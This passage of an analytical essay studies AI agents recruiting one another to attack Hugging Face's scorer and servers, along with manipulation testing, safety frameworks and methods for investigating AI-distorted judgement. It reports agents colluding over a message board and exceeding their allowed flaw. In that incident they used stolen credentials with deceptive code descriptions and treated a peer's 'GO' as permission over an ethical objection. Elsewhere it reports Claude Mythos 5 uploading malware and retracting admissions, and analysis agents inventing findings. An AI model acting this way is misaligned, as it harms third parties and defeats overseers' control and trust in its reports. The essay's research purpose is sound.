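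The message to KAM1196A is closer to persuasion than the order to EARLY[big], because it gave reasons that KAM1196A could inspect and reject. The most important reason was false, since the scorer would have accepted the flag that KAM1196A was worried about. But the sender and most of the board seem to have believed it, so the message doesn't look like deception. It still pressured an agent that was trying to delay.

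In another case, the agent that authorised an experiment told the volunteer that it might not recover and should proceed only if it accepted that risk. The volunteer considered this and went ahead, which looks more like informed consent than manipulation.

### The agent that backed out

Agent 49903 first proposed leaving a program behind to report on the scorer. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea. Agent 49903 then prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting.

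In its recorded reasoning, the agent was more than 90 per cent confident in the flag it had calculated. It concluded "Don't" after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its submission in more than 20 per cent.

One simple rule would produce all three decisions. An agent that cared about its own task and about the others would give up its run if

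value of the information to the others > its chance of passing × value of passing

EARLY[big] put its chance of passing near zero. ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that its chance was zero and that the information was worth a great deal. 49903 thought it had something to lose and expected little benefit. If the agents did decide by weighing chances, benefits and losses in this way, a recruiter could get its way by changing an agent's estimates, without overriding its judgement. Bad estimates would be enough to produce bad decisions, even if every agent reasoned honestly.

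49903's decision is also evidence against the idea that the group controlled its members. But as far as is known, nobody pressed 49903 the way others pressed KAM1196A, so comparing the two doesn't show that 49903 would have resisted such pressure.

### Whether they shared a goal

Most agents on the board had impossible tasks, so they already had a use for a way to fool the scorer before anyone wrote to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

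This explains much of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the recorded reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
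| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't check the classifications in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may not be why it acted. But the timing is consistent with the stated reasons. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then the share rose rapidly to over 90 per cent. The news influenced the agents that joined, because they are unlikely to have done so at that moment without it, but it didn't have to change their goals.

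A shared goal explains the sacrifices less well. A poisoned agent that thought it had nothing to lose could have just stopped working, so it must also have had some inclination to help the others.

### Whether training had taught them to cooperate

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which exchange information through a dedicated tool. OpenAI says in its technical report that some agents learned during training to improvise other channels when they didn't have the tool, and that further training reinforced this behavior. The main model in the incident was trained while an earlier improvised message board existed.

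The agents behaved as one would expect after such training. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. One agent used the word "altruistic" for a program that would help its peers after its own run had ended. The recruiters were therefore writing to agents already disposed to help, so they may only have had to say what help they needed.

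### Whether they took messages for orders

The agents' original instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. But to a language model, an assignment on the board can look much like an instruction from a user. Wijk and colleagues say the agents may have mistaken such messages for instructions, and one researcher told the team that training to collaborate could explain the behavior. The team didn't investigate this.

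The clearest example comes from OpenAI. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system stopped to reason, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

OpenAI says that agents can be manipulated if they don't consistently distrust goals from other agents, and gives this as an example. "Manipulated" seems fair here, whatever the sender intended. The agent had raised an ethical objection, and the message "GO" didn't address it. The sender also had no authority to permit an attack on another company. The message worked because the agent had a weakness, which was mistaking a peer's approval for permission, and because the deadline left it little time to notice the mistake.

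Messages could also stop an agent. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email on the grounds that it would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The first agent wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" and dropped the idea. Here the veto came with a reason, so either one could have stopped the first agent.

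Simple obedience doesn't explain everything the agents did. EARLY[big] argued before it agreed, KAM1196A stalled, and some agents refused to take part in the attack. One of them called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." According to OpenAI, an agent also complained that another had ignored its requests to pause.

### Whether the copies were simply alike

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model. When hundreds of copies of one model do the same thing, each may have reached the same decision separately from the same information, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of influence than it would be among hundreds of people. If each copy had a 90 per cent chance of joining once it learned that a method worked, about 90 per cent would join without any persuasion.

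Agents on the board created mailboxes both independently and by imitation. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Later, a different agent looked at a mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention", and made its own. Counting the mailboxes alone would not have shown which agents had copied the idea.

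Copies of the same model made different choices, so something other than their similarity must have led one to attack and another to refuse, such as its task, its budget, the messages it had read, or randomness in how the model picks its words. Their similarity may have made persuasion easier, since an argument that one copy produces is likely to seem sensible to another. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, and suggest that this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

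Nearly all the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Some of them joined the attack too, so the tendency wasn't limited to the internal model. But both are OpenAI models and may have learned it from similar training.

The explanations can all be partly true, and I can't confidently say how much each contributed. The evidence that the agents shared a goal is strongest for the attack itself. The sacrifices are harder to explain without pressure or persuasion from other agents, because recruits recorded doubts and then adopted what the others had told them.

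### What would separate the explanations

How to prevent another such incident depends on why the agents attacked. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help if the agents obeyed messages they ought to have ignored. It would help less if the agents would have attacked without those messages. In that case it would matter more to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI also plans to do.

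The existing transcripts could provide some of the evidence. The known cases are mostly agents that agreed, and AI systems selected many of them for the investigators to read. Nobody has reported how many agents the recruiters approached. If three out of three agreed, the recruiters were very effective, but if three out of fifty agreed, they mostly failed. Investigators could also compare the agents that were approached with others that had similar tasks and budgets but received no request.

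A better test would restart an agent many times from just before the decisive message, changing one thing each time:

| Change | What it would suggest if fewer agents gave up their runs |
|---|---|
| Remove the message | The message mattered, beyond what the copies were inclined to do anyway |
| Keep the order but remove the reasons | The reasons persuaded them |
| Keep the reasons but remove the order | They were obeying |
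| Say truthfully that the scorer accepts calculated flags | They had agreed because they thought they had nothing to lose |
| Use a version of the model without training in teamwork | That training made them willing to help |

Measuring control would also require a message urging the agent to keep its budget and carry on. Suppose that out of every 100 copies, 80 gave up their runs when others urged them to, 75 when nobody wrote, and 70 when others urged them to carry on. The measure of control would be 0.80 − 0.70, or 0.10, and the copies' own inclination would explain most of the sacrifices. With 80, 30 and 5, the measure would be 0.75, and whoever wrote the message would largely decide what the agent did.

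Researchers could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result might not apply to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use it.

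## How developers and governments test AI systems for manipulation

Wijk and colleagues could study how OpenAI's agents recruited one another only after the attack. Developers and governments would rather find out how manipulative a model is before the public can use it. Their tests can measure the model's ability to manipulate people when someone tells it to, its inclination to do so when nobody has, or its actual effect on the people who use it. A simple formula connects them:

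people manipulated = conversations × P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose two chatbots each have ten million conversations a day. Chatbot A tries to manipulate people in one conversation in 10,000 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so it manipulates 300 people a day. Chatbot B tries in one conversation in 100 and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so it manipulates 2,000. A test of ability would rank A as more dangerous, although B manipulates more people in ordinary use. But if a fraudster told both chatbots to try to manipulate people in every conversation, A would manipulate three million people a day and B 200,000.

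A's inclination to manipulate is also easy to miss, because a tester who read 1,000 of its ordinary conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no attempt.

### Google's experiments on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictional food supplements.

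About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them or make things up. The rest talked to a version that the researchers had told to use manipulative tactics to pursue its goal. Participants rated their views before and after, and then had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

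Another AI model searched Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given a goal but not told to use them.

The additional tactics rarely made Gemini more effective. On public policy, both versions changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two. In the financial task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. In the health task, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how many people it will sway.

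Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt Gemini's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting its view.

The researchers report the effects as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 20 in 100 people changed sides after reading the cards and 40 in 100 did after talking to Gemini, the odds ratio would be (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or about 2.7, although only twice as many people changed sides. The ratio also depends on how convincing the cards are. In the health task, the version without tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, perhaps because the researchers presented the cards as reviews from focus groups.

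A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and the results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The 8.8 per cent figure also doesn't measure unprompted manipulation, because Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers would have needed another group who talked to Gemini without a hidden goal to measure that.

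### Simulated people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second AI model play the user. Anthropic does this in the audits it reports in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, one model led the conversations and another scored them for problems such as sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions. Such audits can cover thousands of situations, including some that would be unethical to stage with a real person, such as a user in crisis. They measure how the model behaves, but not how its behaviour would affect a person.

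Simulated users can distort measurements of a model's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini in conversations with simulated users, it used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants. They think this is probably because simulated users respond differently, which changes what the model says next.

Simulated users are still less reliable for measuring whether manipulation works. In the experiments on persuasion between models, some models changed their positions more than half the time when nobody tried to persuade them, and meaningless filler made messages more convincing. A chatbot that persuades a simulated user may therefore have learned to exploit a weakness that people don't have. Simulations can also miss manipulation that would work on a person who is lonely or short of money, because a simulated user has no savings to lose and hasn't been talking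 to the chatbot for a year.

Testers can also ask a model to do something it should refuse, which takes little time or effort. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini had become more willing to try. But a model that refuses to recruit for terrorists might still push an expensive fund on a saver, because that request doesn't look extreme.

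### How the UK institute divides influence

The UK AI Security Institute measures deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking separately. Gausen defines deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, persuasion as directly convincing someone to believe or do something, and relationship-seeking as encouraging people to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. The three often work together. For example, a system might lie to win someone's trust and then use that trust to persuade them.

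To study deception, the institute had 16,000 people play games in which they had a reason to withhold information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems superhuman at getting people to reveal that information. The result shows what AI systems can do in a game that rewards deceit, but not whether an ordinary assistant would deceive its users. For evidence on persuasion, the institute relied on Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 77,000 British adults.

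Researchers used steering vectors to edit a model's activations, making versions with stronger or weaker relationship-seeking behavior. They then followed 3,500 people who used these versions for a month. Because the researchers controlled the strength of the behavior, they could attribute differences in people's attachment to it.

Gausen also lists five ways to test for influence, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. The last column shows what each is best placed to measure:

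| Method | What testers do | Best evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Ask the model to influence people in unacceptable ways | Willingness to obey |
| Automated conversation | Have the model talk to a simulated user | Inclination |
| Red teaming | Have experts try to provoke bad behaviour | Ability, and weak safeguards |
| Monitoring of use | Analyse real conversations after release | Inclination in ordinary use |
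| Randomised trial | Compare people who talked to different versions | Effect on people |

She considers randomised trials the gold standard for measuring effects on people, though most testers use the first two methods. Trials can miss rare behaviour, and they can only expose participants to risks that an ethics committee will accept. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes settings, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

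The *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, concluded in February 2026 that AI-generated material was as effective as human-written material at changing beliefs in experiments. It also found that the use of AI for manipulation in the real world was documented but not widespread. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters came later and make the first finding look too modest. The second finding depends on what investigators have detected, and they may miss an assistant that quietly favours one option.

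### Where developers set their limits

Before releasing a model, the largest developers check it against lists of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's list originally included persuasion, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and autonomous action, and OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

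In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now includes an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm and a test that measures it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The threat must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its dangers call for action by society as a whole. It said it would rely on investigating misuse and on its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

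Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. OpenAI's position is consistent, but it depends largely on how the company defines severe harm. A stolen election might not qualify, because it might kill nobody and have no measurable cost. The definition also fits poorly with the concern about people in charge, since persuading one official might be harmless in itself but remove the safeguard against something deadly. Parts of that concern remain in the framework under other names. OpenAI still studies whether models could deceive people as part of a long cyberattack, undermine their safeguards, or deliberately do badly on tests. If a model might be hiding its ability, OpenAI says it will use a test that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on that ability.

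OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand.

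Relying on monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations, because their success depends on fake accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. It is less convincing for advice. An AI system that gives slanted advice may say nothing false in a single conversation, so a monitor could easily mistake it for a helpful one. Monitoring also starts only after people have been exposed, whereas a randomised trial can detect a slant before release.

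By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels in September 2025. These are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this can be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and doesn't say how large a change counts as substantial.

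Google tests a new model before its first public release and sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before the model reaches the critical level. If the model passes that threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and managers must approve it before release. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, managers may take that into account, since Google's model would then add little risk. Google may revise the safety case after release if it finds new problems through monitoring.

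Google treats manipulation as a way people might misuse a model. A model that manipulated its own developers would fall under a different part of its framework, which covers models able to evade basic oversight. So a low score on the human experiments wouldn't show that Gemini can be trusted to advise Google's managers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a capability people could misuse.

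### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

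A bank's AI adviser might have a hidden instruction to steer savers towards a fund that charges 1.5 per cent a year, although an equivalent fund charges 0.5 per cent. If the bank presents the adviser as impartial, the technique is probably deceptive, even if every fact the adviser gives is true. If the bank instead states clearly that the adviser recommends the bank's own products, the technique looks more like ordinary advertising, which the Act's preamble says is not manipulative in itself when it complies with the law.

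The hidden instruction is evidence that the bank aimed to distort behaviour, and an experiment could measure the instruction's effect. Suppose that 50 out of 100 savers choose the expensive fund when the adviser has the instruction, and 20 out of 100 do when it doesn't. If the instruction never deters anyone from choosing the fund, then 30 of the 50 buyers chose it because of the instruction, so there is a 60 per cent chance that a given buyer would have chosen differently without it.

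The experiment wouldn't show whether the adviser impaired savers' ability to decide. If the adviser never mentioned the cheaper fund or explained the fees, savers lacked the information they needed to make an informed choice. If the screen prominently displayed both fees and the adviser merely recommended one fund, the bank would have a much better defence.

Whether the harm is significant depends on the amount lost. An investment of €50,000 that grows by 5 per cent a year before fees becomes about €187,000 after 30 years in the cheap fund and €140,000 in the expensive one. Losing €47,000 of a pension is probably significant, whereas paying €5 too much for a kettle is not. Under the preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. It is less clear whether a chatbot uses a "purposefully" manipulative technique if it learned to flatter in training without anyone wanting it to.

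Tests before release can't easily establish significant harm, because researchers aren't allowed to inflict it on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count smaller changes in belief and behaviour, and treat the use of manipulative tactics as harmful even when they fail. The Act is narrower because it concerns significant harm. A company that sold the agent that influenced the farm analysts would be concealing a slant with a very large effect. But both options were defensible in every decision, so a regulator would struggle to show that anyone had suffered significant harm.

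## How to investigate whether a group's judgement has been distorted

Tests before release measure how a model affects volunteers, but they can't show whether a particular committee's own assistant has misled it. An investigator usually arrives after the decision, with some records to read and a group of people to interview who are sure they made up their own minds.

In a hypothetical case, most of a regional health board's 20 members have used the same AI assistant for a year to summarise research and draft papers. The board votes 18 to 2 to close a small maternity unit, because most members believe births would be safer at a large hospital. Then a journalist discovers that the assistant nearly always recommends large hospitals over small ones. The assistant may have distorted the board's judgement or helped the board see something true.

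The investigator can approach this in five steps:

1. Name the judgement.
2. State what the group would have concluded without the AI.
3. List the other explanations for the judgement.
4. Collect evidence that would look different depending on which explanation is true.
5. Check whether the group's errors lean towards what the AI prefers.

### The judgement and the alternative

"The board has fallen under its assistant's influence" is too vague to investigate. "On 3 March, 18 of the 20 members believed that closing the unit would make births safer" is much better, because it specifies the people, the date and a claim that could be false. It also separates the belief about safety from how members voted, since some may have voted for closure to save money.

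To measure the assistant's influence, the investigator needs to estimate what the members would have believed without it. She should write down her estimate, for example that about 11 of the 20 would have held this belief anyway, before she looks at who used the assistant most.

"Without the AI" could mean that the board had no assistant, or that its assistant had no preference about the size of hospitals. With no assistant, members might have read fewer studies, so comparing against that case mixes the harm of the preference with the benefit of the extra reading. If the complaint is about the preference, the right comparison is with a board whose assistant had no preference.

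A difference alone doesn't prove distortion. If the assistant changed seven minds by finding a sound study that the members had missed, it improved the board's judgement. It distorted that judgement if it changed minds for reasons unrelated to whether the unit is safe, such as a habit the assistant picked up from its training text.

### Other explanations

The assistant may have been right. Something else may have changed everyone's mind, such as a new national guideline or a widely reported death at the unit. The members who already favoured large hospitals may have used the assistant most. Or the members may have influenced the assistant, if it was sycophantic, inferred from their questions that they wanted to close the unit, and then agreed with them.

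| Explanation | What the investigator should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The assistant distorted the judgement | Similar people who study the evidence without it reach a different view |
| The assistant was right | Similar people who study the evidence without it reach the same view |
| Something outside changed minds | Boards without the assistant changed their views at about the same time |
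| Like-minded people chose to use it | The heaviest users favoured closure before they had it |
| The assistant followed the members | It favours closure mainly when the user already does |

More than one can be true. The guideline might have persuaded ten members and the assistant another four.

People choose whether to use an AI system, so a difference between users and non-users may not be an effect of the system. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists and compared the output of those who used coding agents with that of those who didn't. Any gap could come from the agents or from the kind of researcher who takes up new tools early. The survey is the first stage of a study that includes a randomised experiment on access to Claude Code, which can separate these two explanations.

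### What the AI prefers

The fifth step depends on knowing the assistant's preference, which even its developer may not know. One method is to watch what it picks when nobody has asked for a particular option. Amplifying studied which programming tools Claude Code recommends and found that it mentioned one, Redux, 23 times but never as its first choice. Amplifying acknowledges that such a count can't show whether Claude Code prefers a tool because the tool is good or because it appeared often in the training text. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments testing whether two popular coding agents favour their own company's models, a preference with a more obvious beneficiary.

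A cleaner method keeps the evidence the same and changes only the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) had agents analyse the same synthetic medical data to decide whether alcohol, a vaccine or something called only "X" causes a cancer of the throat. The study used ten versions of the data and ran every agent five times on each version for each possible cause.

If an agent's conclusions consistently change with the label, the label is causing the change, but that isn't necessarily bias. There is strong outside evidence that alcohol causes this cancer, so an analyst could reasonably accept the link on weaker data. Changing the method with the label would be much harder to defend. For example, adjusting for things that happened after the exposure can hide a real effect, and the decision to adjust shouldn't depend on whether the exposure is labelled as alcohol or a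 vaccine.

The health board's investigator could give the assistant the two hospitals' safety records with the hospitals' names and sizes swapped. If it still recommends the hospital labelled as larger, its recommendation doesn't depend on the safety records. She should write down the result before she looks at the board's errors, or she may be tempted to find whichever preference in the assistant would explain them.

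### Evidence in the records

Comparing members' current views with those they recorded before they first used the assistant shows who changed their mind. Few groups keep such records, and a member who changed her mind over a year may have done so because of something else that happened that year. Comparing her with members who never used the assistant helps to check for this. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first would leave a useful record, but it might also make people defend what they wrote, which would reduce the influence the investigator is trying to measure.

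She can also trace arguments to their source by finding where each one first appears in the members' papers and checking whether the assistant had produced it shortly before. Distinctive mistakes are much better for this than true arguments, which several people may think of separately. If nine members quote a death rate of 4.7 per thousand where the original study has 7.4, they almost certainly got it from one another or from the same place. But finding the source of an argument doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind, because a member who repeats it may have already made up her mind. The assistant may also have got the argument from a member's question.

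Gaps in the records can mislead investigators. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July 2026 attack, they first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They picked messages at random from the agents' board and could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI later gave them about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in the combined set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

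If the assistant changed members' minds, those who used it most should have shifted their views the most. This dose-response pattern is evidence of influence, but people who like an assistant's conclusions may also use it more. The evidence is stronger if something unrelated to members' opinions affected how much they used it, such as a technical fault that gave some members their accounts three months late. The assistant can also influence a group without producing this pattern. Its first summary may have the entire effect, so that further use adds nothing, or heavy users may repeat its arguments to everyone else at meetings.

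### Evidence from new experiments

The investigator can give the same evidence to a fresh panel of similar people who have never used the assistant and see what they conclude. The panel may disagree with the board because the panel lacks local knowledge, which wouldn't show that the board's judgement was distorted. If the assistant chose the studies in the file, the panel may agree with the board only because both read the same slanted selection, so somebody else should search for the evidence again.

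Anthropic did something similar with an AI system. During a security test, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The original had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original did not address the question 27 per cent of the time. Even so, the original treated the evidence as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time, far more often than the copies did. The distortion came from the model's own earlier work, not from another system's messages.

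A randomised slant is the best evidence that an assistant can change a choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the investigator recruits 60 health managers from other regions and divides them at random into two groups of 30. One group's assistant makes the honest case for closing the unit (option A), and the other group's makes the honest case for keeping it. In the first group 21 people choose A, and in the second 12 do:

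effect of the slant = 21/30 − 12/30 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

Another 60 managers would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 30 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 30) = √0.015 ≈ 0.122

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.122 = 0.06 to 0.54

The slant therefore probably had some effect, which could be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. An effect of 6 points would mean the assistant made little difference, while 54 would mean it determined the decisions of more than half the managers. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people.

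This experiment would show that an assistant can sway people like the board members on a question like this one, but not that the board's own assistant swayed the board. The members had a year to think, and their assistant may have argued less insistently.

The investigator could also give different panels assistants from different companies. If the panels' conclusions vary with the assistant, at least one of the assistants is influencing them. If the conclusions stay the same, the assistants may all be right, or they may share a preference because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

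She could also plant some wrong advice and test whether people follow it as readily as right advice. This would distinguish members who trust all the advice from those who judge it, as with the doctor's patients in the earlier example. But planted mistakes are often easier to spot than real ones, which makes people look more careful than they are.

This test also needs questions with known answers, and nobody may know for years whether closing the unit was right. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer exists, but their analysts' choices had none. As a partial substitute, they checked whether the agent's slant led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so it may be due to chance.

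### Why asking people isn't enough

People can usually report what they read and when, and the investigator should ask them. They are much worse at reporting what changed their minds. A board member can examine her current reasons, but not the view she would have held if the assistant had written something else. The analysts who worked with a slanted agent had the same difficulty. A member who has voted to close a maternity unit also has a strong motive to believe she thought it through herself. She may be right if she says the assistant made no difference, but someone it had swayed would say the same.

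AI systems' accounts of themselves are no more reliable. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic based this largely on what the models had written, and later said that it should have avoided such strong claims on that basis. When researchers interrupted Mythos 5's work to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, compared with 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note. When it admitted some chance of real harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases.

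Investigators can rerun an AI system from an earlier point with one thing changed, which they can't do with a board member. This is the test proposed above for the agents that gave up their runs. Anthropic's researchers did this with Mythos 5. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but didn't clearly change what the model did. When told unambiguously that the host was real, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route.

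### Twenty people who count as three

A group's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when its members' errors are correlated. An 18 to 2 vote would be decisive if the members had reached their views separately, but members who all read the same summary may share its mistakes.

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If each member's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, then the variance of the average error of *n* members is

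(σ² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average error of *k* fully independent people would have variance σ² ÷ *k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent judgements:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

In a second invented example, the board's 20 members have errors with a correlation of 0.3:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 3

So the 20 members provide about as much information as three independent people. Enlarging the board would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Reducing the correlation would help far more. If the members read different sources and ρ fell to 0.05, the same 20 people would provide about as much information as ten independent people.

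Suppose each member alone is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. One member's vote then multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If 20 independent members all agreed, their votes would multiply the odds by about 23 million, while the votes of three independent members would multiply them by about 13. This comparison is rough because the formula applies to averages, not votes, but it shows how much a shared source can weaken the evidence that agreement provides.

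The same arithmetic applies to the experiment with 60 managers. If the managers in each group had discussed the question together and their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.3, each group of 30 would also have counted as about three people. The margin of error would have grown from 24 points to about 75, too wide for the experiment to show anything. The managers should therefore work alone, or the investigator should randomise many separate teams.

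An investigator can't calculate ρ from one decision, because members also agree when they are all correct. Estimating ρ takes many past questions with known answers, and the estimate includes the effect of every source the members share, such as a textbook that half of them read as students. To find the assistant's contribution, the investigator would have to compare ρ before and after the board started using it.

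Separate research teams can also make the same errors if their models have the same preferences, according to Obozrevatel's report on a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues. *Doing more but learning less* (2024) reports that the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett had raised a related worry about "monocultures of knowing" in science, in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI. Those researchers might then believe they were testing every possible hypothesis when they were testing only the ones AI tools can handle.

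### Whether the errors lean

If the assistant was right about them, the board shouldn't make an unusual number of mistakes in favour of large hospitals. The fifth step can therefore distinguish influence from distortion.

Suppose that 12 of the board's forecasts from the past year were wrong, and that 10 of the 12 were too favourable to large hospitals. If errors in either direction were equally likely, 10 or more of the 12 would favour large hospitals only about 2 per cent of the time. The imbalance therefore appears to implicate the assistant.

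But the board may always have leaned that way. If 9 of its 12 errors in the year before it had the assistant were also too favourable to large hospitals, not much has changed. The 12 errors may also all come from one wrong assumption, such as one about travel times, which would make them weaker evidence than 12 independent errors. Whoever decides which forecasts were wrong shouldn't know which way each one leaned.

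### Using AI to investigate AI

Some records are too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had only six days to study about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, as well as transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

The team gave most of the analysis to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports and made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

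Wijk and colleagues also found that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. The two analysis agents may have shared a blind spot, as the shop agent Claudius and its supervisor did.

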